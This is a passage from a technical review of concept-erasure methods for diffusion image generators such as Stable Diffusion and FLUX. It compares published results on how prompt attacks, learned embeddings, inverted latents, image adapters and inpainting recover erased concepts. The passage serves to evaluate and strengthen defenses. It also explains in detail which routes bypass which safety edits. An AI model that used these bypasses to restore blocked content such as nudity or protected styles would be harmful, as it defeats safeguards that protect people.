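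The example is simplified. Real conditioning vectors have 768 numbers each and overlap, so remapping one disturbs others and the solution is a compromise. A prompt also supplies many vectors at once, and an input that brings the parachute back has to work reasonably well in all 32 matrices. Finally, the example assumes that $e_3$ exists and that someone can find it. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real model has such inputs.

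Even without these simplifications, UCE leaves everything after the keys and values unchanged, so anyone who supplies the old keys and values gets the old picture. UCE blocks the concept slightly further into the model than a block in the text encoder would. It is also unreliable on varied prompts. In tests by Li and colleagues, 56.5% of the pictures still showed a church and 29.5% still showed a parachute.

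After a UCE-style edit, RECE, published in 2024, computes which input the new matrices would turn into something close to the old output, erases that input too, and repeats. In the example, it would find $e_3$ in the first round. Lu and colleagues found that the prompt attack succeeded in 7.2% of images after RECE, compared with 26.8% after UCE. RECE can also weaken the model's response to unrelated prompts. When Li and colleagues used it to erase the tench, a freshwater fish, the match between those prompts and their pictures fell sharply. MACE, also from 2024, combines closed-form edits with trained weight adapters to erase many concepts at once, and its developers tested it on 100 artists.

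### Working against the concept itself

Another alternative is gradient ascent, which raises the denoiser's error on pictures of the concept, whereas ordinary training lowers its error on pictures. The error has no upper limit, so the developer has to decide when to stop. In tests by Lu and colleagues, gradient ascent did the most collateral damage of any method.

Pham and colleagues proposed a less direct way to get a similar effect. They first fine-tune the denoiser on pictures of the concept, using an empty caption for all of them, so that it draws the concept more readily without being asked. The resulting change in the weights is the task vector, and they subtract a multiple of it from the original weights:

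$$\tau=\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta,\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\alpha\tau$$

Because the captions are empty, the edit isn't tied to any word. A test of whether this helps used a toy model that draws handwritten digits from a "prompt" of eight numbers, few enough to search systematically. Two copies of the model had the digit zero erased. One learned to draw other digits when asked for a zero, and the other had a task vector subtracted. With five possible values for each number, the search covered 390,625 prompts. Some of these made the first copy draw a zero with very high probability. The copy edited with a task vector was much less likely to draw one, even with the most effective prompt the search found.

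This is good evidence that training on the name alone leaves the concept reachable, at least in a small model. The evidence for task vectors in Stable Diffusion is more limited. After a weak edit ($\alpha=0.75$), the words "Van Gogh" no longer produced the style, but a learned embedding still did. A stronger edit ($\alpha=2.25$) stopped both. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly when subtracting weights will reverse the effect of adding them. Lu and colleagues later found that a model edited this way could still fill in a masked part of *The Starry Night* recognizably.

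STEREO (2025) again searches text inputs, but more thoroughly. Its first stage alternates between looking for an input that brings the concept back and training the denoiser not to respond to that input. Its second stage fine-tunes the model against the collected inputs while protecting other concepts. STEREO changes the same weights as ESD-u.

Lu and colleagues tested all of these methods except MACE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The two columns on the right give the share of images in which a classifier found the erased concept:

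| Method | What it changes in the denoiser | Ordinary prompts | Prompt attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Keys and values in cross-attention | 4.4% | 26.8% |
| ESD-x | Cross-attention | 3.6% | 21.0% |
| ESD-u | Everything except cross-attention | 1.0% | 16.6% |
| Task vector | The whole network | 2.2% | 10.3% |
| RECE | Keys and values in cross-attention | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Gradient ascent | The whole network | 0.6% | 6.5% |
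| STEREO | Everything except cross-attention | 0.0% | 3.7% |

RECE does nearly as well as gradient ascent in the last column, although it changes only the matrices that feed text into the denoiser. Resistance to prompt attacks is therefore a poor guide to how deeply an edit changes the model.

Lu and colleagues also looked at what each model draws in place of the concept as the edit gets stronger. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures moved steadily away from the concept and often settled on one substitute. With ESD, the pictures varied more, and strengthening the edit beyond a certain point changed them little. They take this as support for their distinction between avoidance and destruction, but add that the test can fail because a method that only redirects the prompt may also settle on one substitute.

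### Three methods that train on images

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, define the result they want as a picture. They take images in Van Gogh's style and use an image editor to make a realistic version of each, with the same scene and layout. They then add noise to the latent of the painting, $z_{\text{src}}$, and train the denoiser to recover the latent of the realistic version, $z_{\text{ref}}$. If $z_t=\alpha_t z_{\text{src}}+\sigma_t\epsilon$ is the noisy painting, the noise prediction that leads to the realistic version is

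$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t z_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}=\epsilon+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\,(z_{\text{src}}-z_{\text{ref}}).$$

The right-hand side is the true noise plus a multiple of the difference between the two pictures, so the denoiser learns to treat the style as part of the noise and remove it. Training uses this target both with the picture's caption and with the null condition. Another loss term keeps the denoiser's predictions on the realistic versions close to the original model's. For styles and faces, the method changes 93.5 million weights in the cross-attention layers and the self-attention layers, the latter being where parts of the image exchange information.

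Xiang and colleagues tested the result with six attacks that use prompts or embeddings and with TINA+, their own attack, which uses no text. TINA+ works backward from a picture of the concept to a starting noise, then generates an image from that noise. It recovered Van Gogh's style from the untreated model in 76% of cases, from MACE in 72%, from ESD in 60% and from STEREO in 46%. None of the seven attacks recovered the style from VisualErase. In a test on one celebrity's face, STEREO blocked all six text-based attacks, but TINA+ recovered the face from STEREO 94% of the time and from VisualErase 6% of the time.

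They also varied the training inputs and the weights separately. TINA+ still succeeded in 66% of cases when they trained all the attention layers with captions only, but in just 2% when they trained the same layers with only the null condition. When they used the full method but let it change only the keys and values in cross-attention, TINA+ succeeded in 46% of cases. So to resist TINA+, training has to omit the concept's caption at least some of the time, and it has to change more than the weights that read the text.

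These results show that VisualErase changes more than the response to a prompt, but it is less clear whether it removes the model's knowledge of the concept. VisualErase's training and the TINA+ test both run the denoiser on noisy pictures of the concept with an empty prompt, so a good score on TINA+ is expected. None of the seven attacks changes the weights or adds a module. A denoiser that reliably turns noisy Van Gogh paintings into realistic scenes can presumably still recognize his work in some way.

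A second method, text-image collaborative erasure (TICoE), also trains on pictures of the concept, but only together with text. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) keep ESD's target but vary both inputs, the prompt and the noisy latents. They replace the single prompt with random weighted averages of the conditioning vectors for many prompts, such as "gothic church" and "church tower". The noisy latents come from the original model's pictures of the concept, and a small added network combines each latent with coarser versions of itself. They train the whole denoiser along with this network.

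In TICoE's main test, which erased guns, a prompt attack succeeded in 2% of cases, compared with 20% for ESD. The figure was 38% without the averaged prompts and 16% without the added image network, so most of the benefit came from the averaged prompts. TICoE was also more precise, since the model still drew recognizable goldfish 96.3% of the time after the tench was erased, compared with 75.9% for ESD. But the loss covers only predictions made with the concept's conditioning vectors. Although the images make the training more varied, they don't extend it to generation without a prompt, where VisualErase gained most.

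CeFlune, Li, Liu and colleagues' method, first identifies which part of the denoiser to change. The idea comes from brain imaging, where researchers compare activity during a task with activity at rest. CeFlune runs the model with the prompt "parachute" and again with an empty prompt, and records how each linear layer responds throughout generation. It then selects the layers whose two records are not significantly correlated. For parachutes in Stable Diffusion 1.4, it selected six layers with 11 million weights, about 1% of the model.

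CeFlune then trains only those layers, using pictures unrelated to the concept and a loss with four terms. The first term points the prediction for "parachute" toward an ESD-style target, and the second preserves the part of the prediction unrelated to the concept. The third pushes the prediction away from the concept, and the fourth makes the chosen layers respond to "parachute" as they originally did to an empty prompt.

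The erased concept was absent from 96.8% of images on average across six concepts. Choosing the same number of layers at random lowered this to 67.1%, so the search finds layers that matter. Under five attacks, the concept came back in 23.7% of cases on average, compared with 28.1% for STEREO, the next best method. An attack that optimizes the starting noise still succeeded 43.5% of the time, and brief further training brought back Van Gogh's style.

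CeFlune probably doesn't find the layers where the model stores what a parachute looks like. Its search compares a prompt against no prompt, so it is designed to find layers that respond to the word. If those layers held the only copy of the concept, setting their weights to zero should have destroyed it. But when Li and colleagues did this, the starting-noise attack still succeeded 88.3% of the time, about as often as after training randomly chosen layers.

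### Newer transformer models

Except for CeFlune, the methods above were first developed for denoisers with separate cross-attention layers. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 don't have these. They put the text and the image into one sequence of tokens, and every token attends to every other:

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad Q=[\,Q_{\text{text}};\,Q_{\text{image}}\,],\quad K=[\,K_{\text{text}};\,K_{\text{image}}\,]$$

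In the older design, each cross-attention layer uses the same fixed output of the text encoder. In the newer one, the text tokens take in information from the image at each layer, so after the first layer they no longer represent the prompt alone.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, first tried finding the word's token and setting other tokens' attention to it to zero. This worked for "soccer", but the misspelling "soccerrs" still produced soccer. Their full method trains a weight adapter with ESD's target, rewritten for velocities, and adds a penalty on attention to the concept's tokens. It shuffles the words in the prompts during training so that the model can't rely on their position. Other loss terms protect unrelated concepts, and an optimizer balances these against the erasure.

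EraseAnything++ improves on ESD mainly by better preserving what it isn't meant to erase. Fan and colleagues erased 100 artists' styles from FLUX and tried to keep 100 others. Under both methods, pictures matched the erased artists about equally poorly, with CLIP scores of 20.7 for EraseAnything++ and 20.9 for ESD-x. For the other 100 artists, the scores were 27.3 and 21.2, so ESD-x had damaged those styles nearly as much as the ones it was meant to erase. EraseAnything++ is hardly more resistant to attack. In a test on nudity, one prompt attack succeeded 68.8% of the time against EraseAnything++ and 70.6% against ESD-u, and on another set of attack prompts ESD-x did better than EraseAnything++.

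Li, Liu and colleagues adapted several methods to Stable Diffusion 3 and tested them on their six concepts with ordinary prompts. The untreated model's pictures lacked the requested concept 31.4% of the time. UCE, the edit that takes a second on the older model, raised this only to 35.1%. EraseAnything++ reached 62.6%, although its developers had designed it for FLUX. ESD reached 95.8% but badly damaged other pictures, while CeFlune reached 96.8% with little damage. They ran their five attacks only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it is unknown whether CeFlune resists them as well on Stable Diffusion 3.

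EraseAnything++ still works on the text side, even though the architecture no longer keeps text and image apart. Its adapter changes only the layers that compute queries and keys for text tokens. In editing models that take a reference picture as extra image tokens, the layers that process the picture would therefore be unchanged.

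## Learned embeddings in place of words

Prompt attacks search for words, so they can reach only the conditioning vectors that some string of words produces. A learned embedding can reach others. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced textual inversion, a technique for learning such an embedding, so that people could generate things that are hard to describe, such as their own cat or a favorite toy. Researchers who study erasure later adopted the technique as a test.

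### Fitting one vector

A text encoder begins by splitting the prompt into tokens and looking up a vector for each one. Textual inversion adds a placeholder to the vocabulary, written $S_*$, and gives it a vector $v$ that belongs to no real word. Prompts such as "a photo of $S_*$" then work like any other prompt. An optimizer adjusts $v$ until these prompts lead to pictures like the examples, of which Gal and colleagues typically used three to five:

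$$v^*=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y_v))\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

Here $z$ is the latent of an example picture, and $y_v$ is a prompt in which $v$ is the placeholder's embedding. Training the denoiser lowers this same squared error by changing the weights $\theta$, whereas textual inversion keeps the denoiser and the encoder fixed and changes only $v$, which is 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the search succeeds on a model with parachutes erased, that model can still generate a parachute from at least one input.

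An edited encoder can block a learned vector only if the vector passes through it. Gal and colleagues insert $v$ before the encoder, which then processes it with the rest of the prompt. AdvUnlearn's encoder blocked some of these vectors but let many through. An optimizer can also fit vectors after the encoder, directly among the conditioning vectors, where no edit to the encoder can block them.

TEA's theoretical bound offers little protection against learned embeddings, even those inserted before the encoder. A prompt containing a learned embedding is neither a concept prompt nor an anchor, so TEA's training doesn't make the encoder treat it like a prompt for a clear sky.

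An edited denoiser's changed weights process the learned vector whether it enters before or after the encoder. However, a single vector before the encoder can produce only some combinations of conditioning vectors. A search after the encoder can set each conditioning vector separately, so it might succeed even if a search before the encoder fails.

### The "input filtering" diagnosis

Pham and colleagues used textual inversion to test all seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion published by September 19, 2023. They used each method to erase ten everyday objects, including churches, golf balls and tench. As in their parachute test, they counted the images in which a classifier's top prediction was the erased object.

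Five of the methods change the denoiser's weights. Besides ESD and UCE, these are Ablating Concepts, Forget-Me-Not and Selective Amnesia, each of which steers the model toward a substitute. Pham and colleagues used kangaroos as the substitute for all ten objects. Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion leave the weights alone and change the guidance calculation during sampling. The averages over the ten objects were:

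| Method | What it changes | Object's name in the prompt | Learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 77.9% | Not tested |
| ESD | Weights | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | Weights | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | Weights | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | Weights | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | Weights | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Negative Prompt | Sampling | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | Sampling | 23.0% | 79.5% |

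Learned embeddings also brought back erased artistic styles. On the five-point scale for resemblance to an artist's real work, people rated the erased models' pictures 1.31 on average when the prompt used the artist's name, and 3.7 when a learned embedding replaced the name.

Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods perform a kind of "input filtering". Developers had trained and tested them on the concept's name and related prompts, and the methods blocked those inputs but not others. The term describes how the methods behave, because most of them change the denoiser and have no separate filter that checks the prompt.

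The two sampling methods serve as a baseline because they don't alter any weights, so the model certainly still has the concept. With these methods, learned embeddings brought the concept back about as often as its name does in the untreated model. The rates for ESD and UCE are almost 20 points lower, and those for the other three methods are lower still. Changing the weights may have partly damaged the concept, or only made a good vector harder to find. The search also has to suit the method. Standard textual inversion failed against Negative Prompt, and succeeded only after Pham and colleagues included the altered guidance in the objective.

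Pham and colleagues write that learned embeddings can "fully" circumvent all seven methods, which overstates their results. When they used learned embeddings against Forget-Me-Not, churches and springer spaniels appeared in 0.0% of images. Against ESD, golf balls appeared in only 28.6%, compared with 96.2% for the untreated model. They also point out that models on which the attack worked poorly can produce poor images from unrelated prompts, so the attack may have failed because these models had become worse at generating images in general.

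### Why the vectors also work in the original model

Pham and colleagues also tested the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 with vectors they had fitted to treated models, and the vectors produced Van Gogh's style there too. The paper shows sample pictures of this but reports no success rate.

Let $A$ be the set of vectors that make the original model generate the concept, and $B$ the corresponding set for the treated model. If erasure only blocks inputs near the concept's name, $B$ is $A$ without the vectors near that name. Any vector that works in the treated model then also works in the original, but a vector fitted to the original may be blocked in the treated model.

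In their 2023 preprint, Pham and colleagues interpreted the result differently, as a sign that erasure methods are "merely remapping the concept in token space". But if a method had moved the concept to new vectors, $B$ would lie at least partly outside $A$, and there would be no particular reason for vectors from $B$ to work in the original model. In the same passage of the version published in 2024, they write that the methods suppress the concept for inputs that correspond to its name, and conclude that "some degree of input filtering is occurring", which fits the evidence better. The vector itself may also describe what the concept looks like, in a form that any similar denoiser could follow, but they found that textual inversion works much worse for unfamiliar concepts, which counts against this as the whole explanation.

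### Training against learned inputs

An appendix to the published version describes the problem in terms of probability. For a picture $x$ of the concept, erasure methods lower $P_\theta(x\mid y)$ for certain inputs $y$. Pham and colleagues suggest that a robust method should instead lower the overall probability of the picture,

$$P_\theta(x)=\int P_\theta(x\mid y)\,p(y)\,dy,$$

which is intractable in practice. As a substitute they propose adversarial training, in which the developer searches for inputs that bring the concept back and trains the model on those too. Even a very low $P_\theta(x)$ would not amount to removal, however. It is an average weighted by how often each input occurs, and a fitted vector is an input that would almost never occur by chance.

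Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, built an erasure method around adversarial training. They keep the denoiser's own weights fixed and insert a small network, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer. The erasers add a correction to each layer's output, and together they are only 0.37% of the denoiser's size. Training alternates between attack and defense. In the attack phase, an optimizer fits extra vectors $e_{\text{adv}}$ and joins them to the conditioning vectors $e_c$ for the concept's name, so as to minimize

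$$L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,[e_c;e_{\text{adv}}])-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,e_c)\big\rVert_2^2\Big],$$

where $\theta'$ is the model with erasers and $\theta$ the model without them. A low value means that the extra vectors have cancelled the erasure. In the defense phase, the erasers learn to suppress the concept with those vectors present. Another loss term discourages corrections outside the part of the image where the attention maps locate the concept.

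Huang and colleagues tested Receler on ten broad categories, such as airplanes, dogs and trucks. When ChatGPT paraphrased the prompts, often leaving out the category's name, the erased concept appeared in 17.6% of Receler's images, compared with 39.9% for ESD and 42.4% for UCE. Without adversarial training, Receler's rate was 26.3%. Prompts from an automated attack tool succeeded 13.7% of the time against Receler and about half the time against ESD and UCE. Receler did little damage to other categories. A detector found them in 82.1% of the images meant to show them, compared with 87.9% for the untreated model.

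### M-ErasureBench

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested whether this resistance extends to other inputs. Their benchmark, *M-ErasureBench*, covers text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents, which are starting noises computed backward from a picture. They applied it to ESD, UCE and Receler on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the same ten categories as Huang and colleagues, and measured the reproduction rate with an object detector.

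For learned embeddings, they distinguish two levels of access. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the treated model and fits the vector to it. In the black-box setting, the attacker fits the vector to the untreated model and then uses it in the treated one. In a variation on the black-box setting, Weng and colleagues add a little random noise to the example picture before fitting, which makes the vector drift in meaning. The untreated model reproduced the concept 96.1% of the time from ordinary prompts. The treated models gave these rates:

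| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, black-box with noise | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Learned embedding, white-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |

ESD's 26.5% on ordinary prompts is much higher than the 0.2% that Pham and colleagues measured, but the tests differ. A broad category like "automobile" is harder to erase than "golf ball", and a detector that searches for an object anywhere in the picture is more likely to register a match than a classifier that counts only its top guess.

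The results for ESD and UCE are consistent with $B$ being $A$ with a piece missing. Vectors fitted to the untreated model often fail in the treated one, as they would if many of them lay in the blocked region near the name. Adding noise to the example image moves the vectors, and many more of them then work. Fitting the vectors to the treated model, which lets the search avoid the blocked region, raises the success rate above 90%.

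Receler does well in every row except the last, where its average is 56.0% and results vary widely between concepts. Learned embeddings brought back dogs in 92.0% of images, although ordinary prompts had done so in only 2.0%. Trucks, automobiles and ships also came back in more than 80% of images, but horses in only 22.7% and birds in 18.0%. Learned embeddings may get past Receler because the attacks in its training always include the concept's name, with extra vectors added to it. Textual inversion leaves the name out, so it can search inputs that Receler's training never covered.

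Weng and colleagues say white-box access is rarely realistic. That is fair for a hosted service that lets users upload embeddings but keeps its weights private. When a developer releases the weights, anyone who downloads them has white-box access.

These tests fit each vector to a single picture, so the vector can capture other things in the picture besides the concept. *PROBE* (2026) applies the one-vector test to text-to-video models, where a vector trained only to reproduce the examples may also capture things that tend to appear with the concept. To address this, PROBE adds a loss term that ties the vector to the concept's own structure in space and time.

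### A stronger gate or removal

Lu and colleagues ran textual inversion on seven edited denoisers, including one from STEREO, the most thorough of the adversarially trained methods. In the table, the column for learned embeddings gives the share of images in which a classifier detected the erased concept. The last column gives the share in which it detected other concepts when the prompt named them.

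| Method | Learned embedding | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |

RECE resisted the prompt attack nearly as well as gradient ascent did, but learned embeddings succeeded against it almost as often as against ESD-x. RECE's search for inputs that bring the concept back evidently misses many of them.

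Lu and colleagues' result for ESD-u is about half of what Pham and colleagues found, although both studies used the same variant for objects and had nine of ten objects in common. Lu and colleagues also included three art styles, trained their own copies and ran the search with different settings. A low rate therefore depends partly on how the search was done and can't prove that no working vector exists. Lu and colleagues found textual inversion the strongest of their tests overall, but other tests succeeded on some concepts where it failed.

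The three most resistant methods also do the most damage, but a general loss of drawing ability can't be the main reason for their low scores. STEREO draws unrelated concepts about 70% as reliably as UCE. If the erased concept had suffered only the same general damage, learned embeddings should have recovered it in about 50% of images. They recovered it in 6.3%, so STEREO evidently does something specific to the erased concept.

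*SuMa* (2025) describes a similar trade-off. Learned embeddings get past AdvUnlearn and RACE, another adversarially trained method, while STEREO stops them but lowers image quality. SuMa's own method maps the directions that represent a narrow concept onto those of a close neighbor, so that a request for a garbage truck produces a semi-trailer truck. It resists attack about as well as STEREO with better image quality, which suggests that some of the loss in quality is avoidable.

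Whether an adversarially trained method removes a model's knowledge of a concept depends on which part of the model it changes, as well as on its test scores. Receler adds erasers that are separate from the original weights, which it leaves unchanged. Anyone who has the files can take the erasers out and recover the untreated model, so Receler would be a gate even if learned embeddings never succeeded against it. The same applies to S-GRACE, from *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), which fits embeddings to a concept and trains the text encoder to erase them. Putting the original encoder back would undo its protection.

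STEREO is harder to judge because it changes the denoiser's own weights, so there is no separate part to take out. Its resistance to learned embeddings is good evidence that it blocks the text path much more strongly. It is weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed, because STEREO's training and this test both use inputs that enter where text does. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TINA* that attacks and defenses have both concentrated on text while the visual knowledge stayed in the model. Their text-free attack, TINA+, got past STEREO nearly half the time when the target was Van Gogh's style. Receler did even worse on inverted latents, where Weng and colleagues measured a reproduction rate of 94.4% with an empty prompt.

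## Image prompts, inpainting and part-finished images

STEREO and Receler train against inputs that enter the model where text does. Many image generators also accept pictures. If a prompt for a parachute produces only sky, a user can instead supply a photo of a parachute, or a photo with part of the canopy painted out. Each way of supplying a picture connects to the denoiser at a different point, and an erasure method can affect the result only if the picture's signal passes through weights that the method changed.

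### How a picture reaches the denoiser

The best-known image-prompt adapter is IP-Adapter, from 2023. According to *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), which presents a model that both generates and edits images, developers commonly use IP-Adapters for style reference, where the model borrows the style of a supplied picture. The adapter has its own image encoder, which turns the picture into a handful of vectors. It also gives each cross-attention layer a second pair of matrices, which turn those vectors into keys $K'$ and values $V'$. The layer's output becomes

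$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V+\lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK'^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V'.$$

The first term is the usual response to the prompt, the second is the response to the picture, and $\lambda$ sets the picture's weight.

Nothing in the second term comes from the text encoder, so TEA, AdvUnlearn and HiRM can't affect it. UCE can't either, because it rewrites $W_K$ and $W_V$, and the adapter has its own matrices. In the example with three inputs, UCE made "parachute" give sky, but an adapter could supply the old output $(1,0)$ without using the edited matrix. ESD-x has slightly more effect, since it also retrains the matrix that computes the queries, which both terms use. ESD-u, gradient ascent and task vectors change the layers around cross-attention, and the picture's signal has to pass through those layers.

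The first term is still the edited response to the prompt, so if the user also types "parachute", it pulls the image toward sky while the second term pulls it toward a parachute. The user can avoid the pull toward sky by typing something neutral or leaving the prompt empty.

ControlNet, also from 2023, adds spatial features. It takes a map of the desired layout, such as outlines, depth or a pose, and consists mainly of a trained copy of the denoiser's first half. The copy processes the map together with the noisy latent and the prompt, and adds its output to the features that the denoiser's second half uses. Because the copy comes from an unedited model, attaching ControlNet to a model treated with ESD adds half of an untreated denoiser, including cross-attention layers that still respond to the word "parachute". How much of the concept this would bring back is hard to predict, because the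 copy learned to convey layout and the treated denoiser still produces the final image. Edits to the text encoder remain more effective here, since ControlNet receives the same conditioning vectors as the denoiser. But they don't affect the map, and the outline of a church may be enough for a detector to recognize one.

In image-to-image generation, the sampler adds noise to the latent of the supplied picture and begins partway through the usual steps. The more noise it adds, the less of the picture survives. In inpainting, the sampler restores the known part of the picture at each step, with a suitable amount of noise, and the denoiser fills in the rest. Some inpainting models instead take the masked picture and the mask as extra inputs. With either method, the visible part influences the missing part through the denoiser's convolution and self-attention layers, which UCE and RECE leave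 unchanged.

Many newer editing models turn the supplied picture into tokens and add them to the sequence that the denoiser processes. An edit to the model affects these tokens only if it changes weights that image tokens use, or changes the text tokens that they attend to. *FLUX.1 Kontext* describes editing over several turns, in which each result becomes the input for the next request. A service that works this way takes pictures as input even if users can't upload any.

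| How the picture enters | Edit to the text encoder | Edit to keys and values (UCE, RECE) | Edit to the rest of the denoiser (ESD-u, STEREO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-prompt adapter | Bypassed | Bypassed | On the path |
| ControlNet | Affects the prompt but not the map | Bypassed by the copy's own layers | On the path, except for the copy |
| Image-to-image, inpainting | Affects only the prompt | Affects only the prompt | On the path |
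| Reference tokens | Often bypassed | Depends on which tokens use the edited weights | On the path |

An edit "on the path" could affect the picture's signal, but only experiments can show whether it does, and most have used text. Weng and colleagues note that developers test most erasure methods only on text prompts. Neither their benchmark nor the broader tests by Lu and colleagues use an image-prompt adapter or a ControlNet, so the argument here about those two tools is based on how the parts connect.

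Some newer methods use pictures when erasing a concept. Li and colleagues' TICoE paper mentions one, Co-Erasing, which uses reference images to cover more of a concept than a prompt can. This should help with descriptions that leave out the concept's name, but training on pictures doesn't by itself block the routes in the table. An adapter's keys and values would still bypass an edit made only to the matrices that process the text.

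These routes also differ in how much they reveal about the model's knowledge. An image-prompt adapter compresses a photo of a parachute into a few vectors, so the denoiser has to supply most of the detail. An editing model receives the photo as thousands of tokens and could copy much of the parachute from them. A parachute in the editing model's output is therefore weaker evidence that the model already had the knowledge to draw one.

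### Avoiding a concept or making it unlikely

Lu and colleagues designed their tests to tell guidance-based avoidance from destruction-based removal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a picture $x$ given a prompt for concept $c$ is

$$p(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(c\mid x).$$

Avoidance changes how the model responds to a prompt, so a model made to avoid parachutes is still as likely as before to generate one when no prompt is involved. Destruction-based removal lowers the concept's "unconditional likelihood", which is the probability that the model generates it without a prompt.

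The two mechanisms should produce different results when something other than the prompt brings generation close to a parachute. A denoiser that only avoids parachutes should draw one again, while a denoiser for which parachutes have become unlikely should turn the picture into something else.

Lu and colleagues tested this on the same seven edited denoisers and 13 concepts as before, generating over 100,000 images. Besides textual inversion and a prompt attack, they used tests that keep the ordinary prompt and interfere with the latent. In these tests, the edited denoiser fills in a masked picture, finishes a picture that the original model began, or generates a picture while noise is added or a classifier steers the process. For objects, they counted the pictures in which the classifier's top prediction was the erased concept, and for styles they used CLIP similarity scores.

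### Finishing a picture that the original model began

In the completion test, the untreated Stable Diffusion 1.4 runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, and the treated model then finishes the image from that latent. After five steps the latent still looks like noise but already contains hints of the layout. The last column of the table comes from the added-noise test.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise |
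|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

All seven methods do well on ordinary prompts, but for the first four, five steps by the original model bring the concept back in about a third or more of pictures. After ten steps, the concept appears in 62.1% of UCE's pictures. The same model draws unerased concepts 75.0% of the time, so the ten steps undo most of the erasure.

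RECE's result is the most surprising, because it had done about as well as gradient ascent against the prompt attack. In the completion test after five steps, the concept returned in 36.5% of RECE's pictures, compared with 1.1% for gradient ascent. RECE's completed pictures also had the highest CLIP similarity to the erased concept of any method, at 28.8, while the untreated model scored 30.2. RECE's repeated search closes off text inputs, but the completion test supplies the concept through the latent, for example as a faint parachute.

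STEREO fails later. After five steps it looks nearly as good as gradient ascent, but after ten its rate rises from 3.2% to 21.2% and its similarity score from 23.9 to 27.8. A test that stopped at five steps would have missed the failure. Apparently STEREO can steer generation away from a very rough sketch of the concept, but does so less reliably once the sketch is clearer.

A treated model may also score high in this test because the original model did part of the drawing. A later latent already contains more of the concept, so the treated model may only be refining what is there. The low scores for gradient ascent and task vectors are evidence against this, because those models started from the same kind of latents and seldom finished the object. General damage can't explain their low scores, since gradient ascent still draws unrelated concepts 52.2% of the time.

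But gradient ascent is an imperfect comparison. It trains the denoiser to make large errors on pictures of the concept, so the denoiser may actively spoil a half-drawn parachute. A model never trained on parachutes might finish one fairly well from its general knowledge of fabric and rope. The large difference between the methods therefore doesn't show how much of UCE's 62.1% comes from stored knowledge.

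### What the inpainting score measures

For the inpainting test, Lu and colleagues took pictures of the concept made by the untreated model, masked a square in the middle of each and had each treated model fill it in. The classifier then recognized the concept in 77.7% of the pictures for the untreated model, 69.1% for UCE and still 61.7% for gradient ascent. Taken at face value, these results would mean that all seven methods leave most of the concept in place.

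However, the classifier is applied to the whole finished picture, and the masked square covers only about a fifth of it. If the square hides the middle of a church, the spire and the ends of the walls may still be visible, so the classifier can recognize a church whatever the model puts in the gap. Interpreting the score requires knowing how often the classifier recognizes the same pictures when the square is filled with something neutral. The narrow range of scores, from 61.7% to 69.1%, suggests that much of each score comes from the part the model didn't draw.

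CLIP similarity is more informative here, because Lu and colleagues computed it only inside the square, specifically to avoid inflating it:

| Method | Classifier, whole picture | CLIP similarity, inside the square | CLIP similarity, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 77.7% | 29.5 | – |
| UCE | 69.1% | 26.9 | 22.4 |
| ESD-x | 69.1% | 26.8 | 21.1 |
| RECE | 68.2% | 26.3 | 21.2 |
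| Task vector | 66.8% | 25.9 | 23.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.7% | 24.8 | 24.3 |
| ESD-u | 68.5% | 23.9 | 20.9 |
| STEREO | 63.8% | 22.7 | 19.6 |

The two measures differ most for ESD-u. Its classifier results are almost the same as UCE's, but the content generated in the square resembles the concept less than with any other method except STEREO.

Comparing the last two columns gives a rough idea of how much the surrounding picture helps each model. Similarity is 4.5 to 5.7 points higher inside the square than on ordinary prompts for UCE, ESD-x and RECE, the three methods that change only cross-attention. The difference is about 3 points for ESD-u, STEREO and task vectors, and 0.5 for gradient ascent. One would expect this pattern if information from the visible part of a picture reaches the square mainly through layers that cross-attention edits don't change.

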